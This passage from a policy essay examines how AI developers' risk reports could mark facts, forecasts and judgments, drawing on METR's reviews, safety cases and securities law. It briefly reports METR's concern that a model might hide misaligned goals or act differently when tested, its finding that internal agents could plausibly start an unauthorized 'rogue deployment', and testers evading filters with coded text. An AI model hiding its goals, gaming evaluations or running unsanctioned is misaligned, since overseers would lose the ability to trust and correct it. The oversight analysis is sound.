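This method fails for rare catastrophes. Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. After a decade without such an attack, the lowest estimate would score almost exactly 0 and the highest would score 0.0004. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one estimate is 400 times the other. Even if 1 in 50 were correct, there would be a 98% chance of a decade without an attack.

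Forecasts of nearer-term indicators can be checked soon enough to be useful. A developer could forecast its next model's score on CoBench (Anthropic's test of research ability) or whether paid testers will get past a filter within 100 hours. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) still found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete.

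A developer that chooses its own questions can get an excellent score by picking ones with nearly certain answers. Outsiders could choose some of the questions, or compare the developer's score with another forecaster's on the same questions.

### Reviewing a judgment

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are the most developed examples of outside experts checking a judgment about catastrophic risk. METR rates each major claim on whether Anthropic presents the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim after also considering evidence from elsewhere. These are some of its ratings from March 2026.

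| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Information | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |

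METR accepted the main conclusion but found the argument for it weak, and readers could not have seen this from a single overall grade. It reached a similar verdict in May on automated research, where Anthropic had relied on a staff survey. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its judgment about sabotage if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

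The uncertainty in the last row also makes the row above it less reassuring. If the model could hide its goals from the assessment, finding no sign of bad goals would be much weaker evidence that it has none. METR worried in particular that the model might recognize tests and behave differently in them.

Reviewers can also improve a report before the public sees it. During the 2025 review, Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised, and METR's list shrank from 23 issues to 12. Readers got a better report but could not see everything that had been wrong with the draft. In 2026 METR published separate reviews of the February 11 version and the March 3 revision and listed the nine issues it had dropped because of Anthropic's changes. Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 report, said they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern.

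### Who sets the terms?

During the March 2026 pilot, Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's review. METR reports that it rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model, without affecting any major conclusion. METR had permission to say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none had appeared. Still, a veto makes favorable reviews less convincing, because readers can't know whether they would have seen an unfavorable one. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not block a review.

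METR read the full text and checked the five passages redacted from the public version. It thought that publishing them would not have helped readers much, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included facts that it shared only in private messages. Its review therefore gave readers more assurance about the redactions than about what Anthropic left out of the text entirely.

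Anthropic's current policy gives reviewers more freedom. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. They receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

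However, the policy requires such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions prevent outside readers from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In August, it concluded that its models had not, while METR thought they plausibly had, so whether a review was mandatory depended partly on the kind of judgment a reviewer would examine. The Trust can also request a review, but that review may be private.

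METR had more independence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its own assessment of four developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not think the agents could make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

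The companies approved which of their private facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They could leave the project silently before approving any disclosures, so a company that expected to look bad could have done so. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It considered its working relationships with the companies when making such choices. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these limits helps, but the absence of a criticism doesn't mean there was nothing to criticize.

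### Experts who answer for their part

US securities law gives outside experts a more formal role. If a registration statement names an accountant, engineer or appraiser as having prepared or certified part of it, that person must consent in writing. Investors can then sue the expert under Section 11 over a material error in that part. The expert has a defense if a reasonable investigation gave good grounds to believe that the part was accurate. For example, an engineer who certifies an oil company's reserves can be liable for errors in the reserve figures, but not for errors in the company's account of its lawsuits.

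In a risk report, a similar system would put a biologist's name on the judgment about biological weapons, in wording the biologist had approved. It would also let reviewers control how developers cite their findings. In its September system card, Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own. If that description had required METR's consent, readers could be sure that METR had accepted it.

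Copying the liability that securities law places on experts would be riskier. Few organizations can review these reports, and a nonprofit that might face a large lawsuit could refuse to review them or hedge every sentence. Securities law also lets a company's directors rely on the part of a filing an expert prepared if they have no reasonable ground to doubt it, so naming an expert can give others a reason to check less.

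Financial auditors offer another model. Since 2019, auditors of the largest US listed companies have had to describe any "critical audit matters" in their reports. These relate to material accounts or disclosures and require especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. Auditors explain why each matter was difficult and how they dealt with it, for instance by testing the assumptions behind a valuation. If the accounts are materially wrong, auditors must say so in their main opinion and can't use this section to soften the news.

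METR does something similar when it identifies the weakest parts of Anthropic's argument. But financial auditors can check a company's figures against detailed accounting rules, while METR has no agreed standard for when a risk is "very low". A critical-matters section in a review of a risk report could show readers where the experts had struggled, but the final rating would still lack the authority of a financial audit.

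### Finding commitments that have changed

To check whether a developer kept a promise, readers need to know which version of the promise applies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) collects the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traces 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, such as a weaker obligation or a different threshold, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

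Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies did not clearly identify 252 of them (64%). For 134 of the 252, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the other 118 (30% of all the changes) at all.

Companies also failed to clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold partly as AI progress accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced the number and dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

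Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the later reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but matched much better on whether the company had mentioned the change at all. The 64% figure is therefore less reliable than the 30% figure. Neither figure shows that anyone meant to hide a change, since people who write a summary may describe only the parts they worked on.

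California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but a company can explain why it made a revision without listing everything it changed. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing every edit would also help. Anthropic publishes such copies for most revisions of its policy, but not for the largest, in February 2026, which contained 86 material changes. For one smaller revision, Zhu found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, though readers still had to work out which edits mattered.

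## How should a risk report mark its claims?

A developer could distinguish facts from judgments in a risk report by putting them in separate chapters, labeling every sentence, or adding a table of key claims with links to the passages that support them. A marked-up policy doesn't make this distinction, because it shows only which words the developer changed.

### Chapters, labels or a table

Anthropic uses a version of the first design. Its policy has separate headings for "factual information" and "risk analyses". Separate chapters show an auditor where to start, but an argument about risk combines facts and judgments. To see why a developer calls a risk "low", a reader needs the test result, the developer's interpretation of it and the state of the filters side by side, and this design puts them in different chapters. It also makes any judgment in the factual chapters look better supported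 than it is. That can happen without any intent to mislead, since Anthropic's policy puts the effectiveness of safeguards, which takes judgment to assess, under "factual information".

Labelling every sentence would be more precise but impractical. Anthropic's August report has 186 pages, so at twenty sentences a page it would need about 3,700 labels. Most would be on sentences that nobody would bother to check, and readers would soon stop noticing the labels. Many sentences would also need two labels because they combine a fact with a prediction.

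In *Operational AI Washing*, securities lawyers King, Roman and Janvier (2026) advise companies that attribute layoffs to AI. They recommend stating the present fact plainly, then putting the projection in a new sentence with a verb such as "expects". In their invented example, a company announces that its automation project "has reached operational maturity", so it is cutting a tenth of its staff and expects to save about $50 million a year. The savings are a forecast, but the project's maturity is a claim about the present, which internal records could contradict.

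When a sentence mixes a claim about the present with a forecast, most courts would separate the two themselves, as in the Tellabs case. The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Quality Systems* (2017), holding that a materially false statement about the present can also remove the forecast's legal protection.

An AI developer could follow the same advice. "Because our filter covers every service, we expect misuse to stay rare this year" would become "On May 1, our filter covered all eleven of our services. We expect misuse to stay rare this year." The first sentence now has a date and a number that someone can check, and neither sentence needs a label. But the lawyers' advice is meant to get lawsuits dismissed, and a developer can misuse it by putting "we believe" in front of an awkward fact.

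A table of key claims takes readers less effort to use than the other designs. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose one, which they call a claim inventory, for conference papers on AI safety. Researchers would list each safety claim with its scope, its uncertainties and the materials needed to evaluate it. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that preparing the inventory may take several hours, which is not much for a report that comes out two to four times a year.

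In their invented sample entry, researchers claim that a model stays below a danger threshold, based on 2,400 prompts about weapons. They add that they gave the model no extra tools, did not estimate how often the AI graders were wrong, and did not control for the model recognizing the test. From these few lines, readers can judge how far to trust the claim. In another sample entry, training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%. The verb must be a slip, since the rate went up, and readers can easily spot it because the figures are right beside it.

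The developer's main opportunity to cheat is choosing what goes into the table. Vishwarupe and colleagues face a similar problem, since researchers might avoid their rules by not claiming to have found anything dangerous. They therefore apply the rules to any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result. A risk report could likewise be required to include an entry for every dangerous capability the developer tested and every claim that a rating depends on.

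| Design | Readability | Ease of checking | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chapters | Facts are easy to find, but the argument is hard to follow | An auditor can work through the factual chapters | Put a judgment in a factual chapter |
| A label on every sentence | Poor in a long report | Precise, but important claims are hard to find among trivial ones | Label an awkward fact as an opinion |
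| A table of key claims | Good if the table is short | Each entry identifies the evidence to check | Leave an awkward claim out |

The table looks like the best of the three, provided that the text behind it keeps facts and forecasts in separate sentences.

### Safety cases

Engineers use a safety case to show how claims fit together, which a plain list doesn't do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both included them in their safety frameworks.

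Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that a model is safe to release with certain filters. Narrower claims branch out below it, and evidence such as test results is at the bottom. Arguments connect the levels by explaining why each one is enough to support the level above. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of such arguments, including breaking a claim into smaller ones and using a proxy for the ability that is the real concern.

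Developers can easily leave out these arguments, which contain most of the judgments. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A test result alone cannot establish that claim. Someone also has to judge that the test covers the attacks that matter, and critics can dispute that judgment only if they can see it.

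Anthropic did better on this point in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage. It wrote that its general claims about Claude Opus 4 gave significant reassurance but were not "sufficient on their own", and then analyzed the most important routes to sabotage one by one.

A tree also makes it easier to see which other claims fail when one turns out to be wrong. In August, Anthropic put its doubts about covert capabilities in a different section from the claims they affect. Mowshowitz complains that at several points the company "essentially concedes versions of my objections" without changing its conclusions. If each entry in a table listed the claims it depended on, the developer would know which conclusions to reconsider after conceding a point.

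Readers could also see how uncertainty accumulates over an argument. If a conclusion needs four independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

A safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think this could happen to AI developers because research on AI safety cases concentrates on release. A developer argues that a model is safe because tests found no problem. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but they mainly argue that they reduced the danger at every stage of design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case early in development and keep updating it until they retire the system.

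The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection to safety cases. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is reasonable, since people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for support for that conclusion.

One remedy is to look for "defeaters", specific reasons an argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends involving people from outside the company in the search. It also notes that frontier developers have no standard guidelines for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves. A full tree of claims and defeaters would be too much for most readers, so a developer could publish it as an appendix and copy the main ones into the table.

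### What each entry needs

The fields in an entry depend on how someone would show that the claim was wrong.

| Kind of claim | Fields |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Test; model version and active safeguards; date; sample; result with its margin of error |
| Statement of practice | What the developer does; on which services; from when to when; which records show it; known gaps |
| Forecast | Event; probability; deadline; who will decide whether it happened, and from what evidence |
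| Judgment | Who holds it; basis; contrary evidence; dissent; what would change it |
| Commitment | Action; deadline; what would count as breaking it; changes since the last version |
| Warning | What could happen; whether it has already happened; if so, how often and how badly |

For measurements, EvalEval plans to add information on contamination, where a model may have seen the test questions in training. A model that has memorized the answers can score high without having the ability being tested. EvalEval's cards include no judgment about whether a score is good enough for safety, because that depends on how and where people use the model. A risk report does need that judgment, but should put it in a separate entry and label it as a judgment.

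The "who holds it" field should identify people or a team, because "we" could mean a unanimous staff or two executives who overruled their biologists. METR's review of the 2025 pilot is a good example of how to record dissent, because it shows readers what the disagreement is about and how much it matters. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. METR considered this unlikely, but wrote that it had slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

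On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) similarly acknowledged that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". But it wrote this on a web page that logs changes to its policy, whereas a table would have put the admission beside the judgment.

The last field in a judgment's entry, which states what would change the judgment, is useful only if the developer can't easily change the standard instead. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The entry should therefore quote the threshold and give its version, especially after a change like the one Anthropic made to its threshold for novel weapons.

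A warning that something could happen needs a field for whether it already has, because "could" can mislead readers if it has. The developer should be able to answer "yes", "no" or "we have not looked everywhere", with a list of the places it checked. Such a list in Anthropic's February report would have omitted the contractors' platforms, where the bioweapon filters were off. An employee or contractor who used those platforms might have noticed the omission.

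### Sixty failed attempts

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can complete a dangerous laboratory task. The model fails all 60 attempts. The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

The result of the test puts a limit on how often the model is likely to succeed. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

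(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

If the true success rate were higher than 4.9%, the developer would see 60 straight failures less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 straight failures.

A 4.9% success rate can still be dangerous if people can keep trying. Someone who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though they would also have to recognize which attempt had worked.

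The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of the tasks in question. Suppose the developer used 12 different problems and gave the model five attempts at each. If the model either always solves a problem or never does, the extra attempts add no information. The developer then has only 12 independent results, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. The entry should therefore give the number of different problems as well as the number of attempts.

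The developer still has several steps to go before it can conclude that the risk is acceptable. All the details below are invented.

| Step | Kind of claim | What the entry could contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed all 60 attempts | Measurement | Version 4.1, filters off, March 3–7, 60 different problems, no successes |
| Its success rate on such problems is at most 4.9% | Measurement, given the assumptions | 95% upper bound; assumes independent attempts and representative problems |
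| The test resembles the real task | Judgment | Three named biologists agree. A fourth thinks the test is harder than the real task, because the model could not search the internet. |
| Better prompting would not help much | Forecast | 15% chance that an outside team with 200 hours gets three or more successes in 60 new attempts by September 30; the team will publish the count |
| The safeguards will hold | Forecast | 10% chance that paid testers get complete instructions past the filter by September 30; an outside biologist will judge whether they are complete |
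| The risk is acceptable | Judgment | Held by the chief executive and the head of safety, who would reconsider if either forecast event happened |

The fourth biologist's dissent matters because a model that fails an unusually hard test might still be able to do the real task. The forecast about safeguards also needs support from other entries, such as a statement of practice about which services have the filter and a measurement of how many attacks it has stopped.

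The developer could replace the forecast about prompting with a measurement by hiring the outside team before releasing the model. Marking the step as a forecast therefore shows readers that the developer left out a test it could have run. The developer would still have to judge whether the test resembles the real task, even after a thousand more attempts.

Even the first row depends on judgment. If the model gets nine of ten steps right, someone has to decide whether that is a failure. But the developer can write down the grading rule and have a second person apply it. If the two graders nearly always agree, people with very different views of the risk can accept the count. If they often disagree, the developer should label the result a judgment. The "measurement" label means that another person who made the same choices would get about the same number.

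### Boilerplate and facts filed as opinions

A developer could fill in every field without saying anything specific, for example by writing that "the company" holds a judgment and that "new evidence" would change it. Listed companies issue vague warnings and intelligence analysts habitually choose "moderate confidence", which suggests that some developers would be similarly vague.

A reviewer can test for boilerplate by asking whether the entry would fit another developer's report just as well, and by looking for entries that haven't changed since the last report even though the model has. This would probably catch the laziest wording, but a determined lawyer could still reword the entry for each report without adding information.

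Companies may also have a selfish reason to be specific. King and colleagues advise companies that warnings give more legal protection the more closely they match the risks management discussed with the board. Judges haven't always rewarded specific warnings, though, so this incentive may be weak.

Filing a contested fact as an opinion is a more serious misuse of the labels. A developer that isn't sure its filter covers every service might write "we believe our filter screens every conversation" and file the sentence as a judgment, hoping it will be harder to challenge. The rules should forbid this whenever a record, a count or a repeated test could settle the claim. The developer can state its uncertainty under "known gaps".

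Someone other than the developer also needs to be able to correct a label. In the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues, researchers choose how much of their evidence to make public, but reviewers can challenge that choice and a confidential panel can change it. External reviewers of a risk report could likewise challenge and change its labels, then publish a list of the changes. This would add little work, because Anthropic already asks reviewers in its policy to explain any disagreement with the report's key claims. But the policy requires external review only in limited circumstances, and without it, nobody outside the company would check the labels.

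A careful table also does little good if executives contradict it elsewhere. King and colleagues warn that investors' lawyers will search for a confident remark by the chief executive and compare it with the cautious wording in a filing. An AI developer would have the same problem if it recorded serious dissent about a model in its table while its chief executive said on a podcast that the company had shown the model to be safe.

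### Details that could help attackers

The "known gaps" field is the most sensitive, because a developer that publishes that its filter doesn't cover a certain service is telling attackers which service to use. The developer should close the gap before reporting it, then report when it began and ended.

Trusted outsiders can examine other sensitive details in private. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare this to specialists examining a software flaw before the public learns of it. Charnock and colleagues describe cases in which sharing details made AI systems safer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the UK and the US access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, including coded text, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. In another case, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's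 internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The public entry could then state who examined the details and whether that person agreed with the claim. Readers would still have to trust the examiner, and some would reasonably prefer to see the evidence. If no outsider has seen the evidence, the developer should say so in the entry.

### Should marked judgments get legal protection?

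A developer that fills in these fields gives its critics material for a lawsuit. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith offers some protection, but developers have little certainty in advance that it will cover them. A safe harbor could make publishing a 5% estimate with two dissenting opinions less risky than writing "risks remain".

The safe harbor for companies' forecasts would be a poor model for risk reports, because it can protect a forecast that managers privately doubted. Readers of a risk report need to know about such doubts.

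A better rule would have courts presume that a marked judgment was reasonable unless the state or a plaintiff showed that it wasn't. The presumption would apply only if the developer met certain conditions.

| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The people named in the entry held the judgment when the developer published it | Insincere ratings |
| The entry includes the contrary evidence and serious dissent that those people knew about | One-sided summaries |
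| The presumption does not cover factual claims in the entry | Facts filed as opinions |
| An outside reviewer has seen the full basis for the judgment | Redactions that hide a weak argument |
| If an event happens that the developer said would change the judgment, it updates the entry within 30 days | Ratings that stay in place after the reasons for them have gone |

The condition on updating has no equivalent in the investor safe harbor. The condition on outside review would be the most expensive, because few organizations can do the work. A regulator could act as the reviewer for developers that can't find one.

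Under this rule, the entry for Anthropic's February rating on automated research would have had to include the five worrying first answers from the staff survey. Anthropic published those answers only in the system card, so it would probably have lost the presumption. If the entry had included those answers, the follow-up and any serious dissent, Anthropic could have kept the presumption even though METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

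Even if the rule protects a poorly supported rating, readers can see weaknesses in a fully stated argument that the developer might otherwise have hidden. The state could also still try to prove that no careful developer would have accepted the argument. A more serious concern is that the rule may not change much, since managers may have reasons for vagueness unrelated to the courts.

The presumption should apply only to claims that a statement was misleading. If a developer releases a model after estimating a 5% chance of disaster, and the disaster happens, the victims should be able to use that estimate in court. Lawyers will therefore still have a reason to discourage frank estimates. A broader safe harbor would remove that reason, but it would also let a developer avoid liability for a dangerous release by publishing a warning first.
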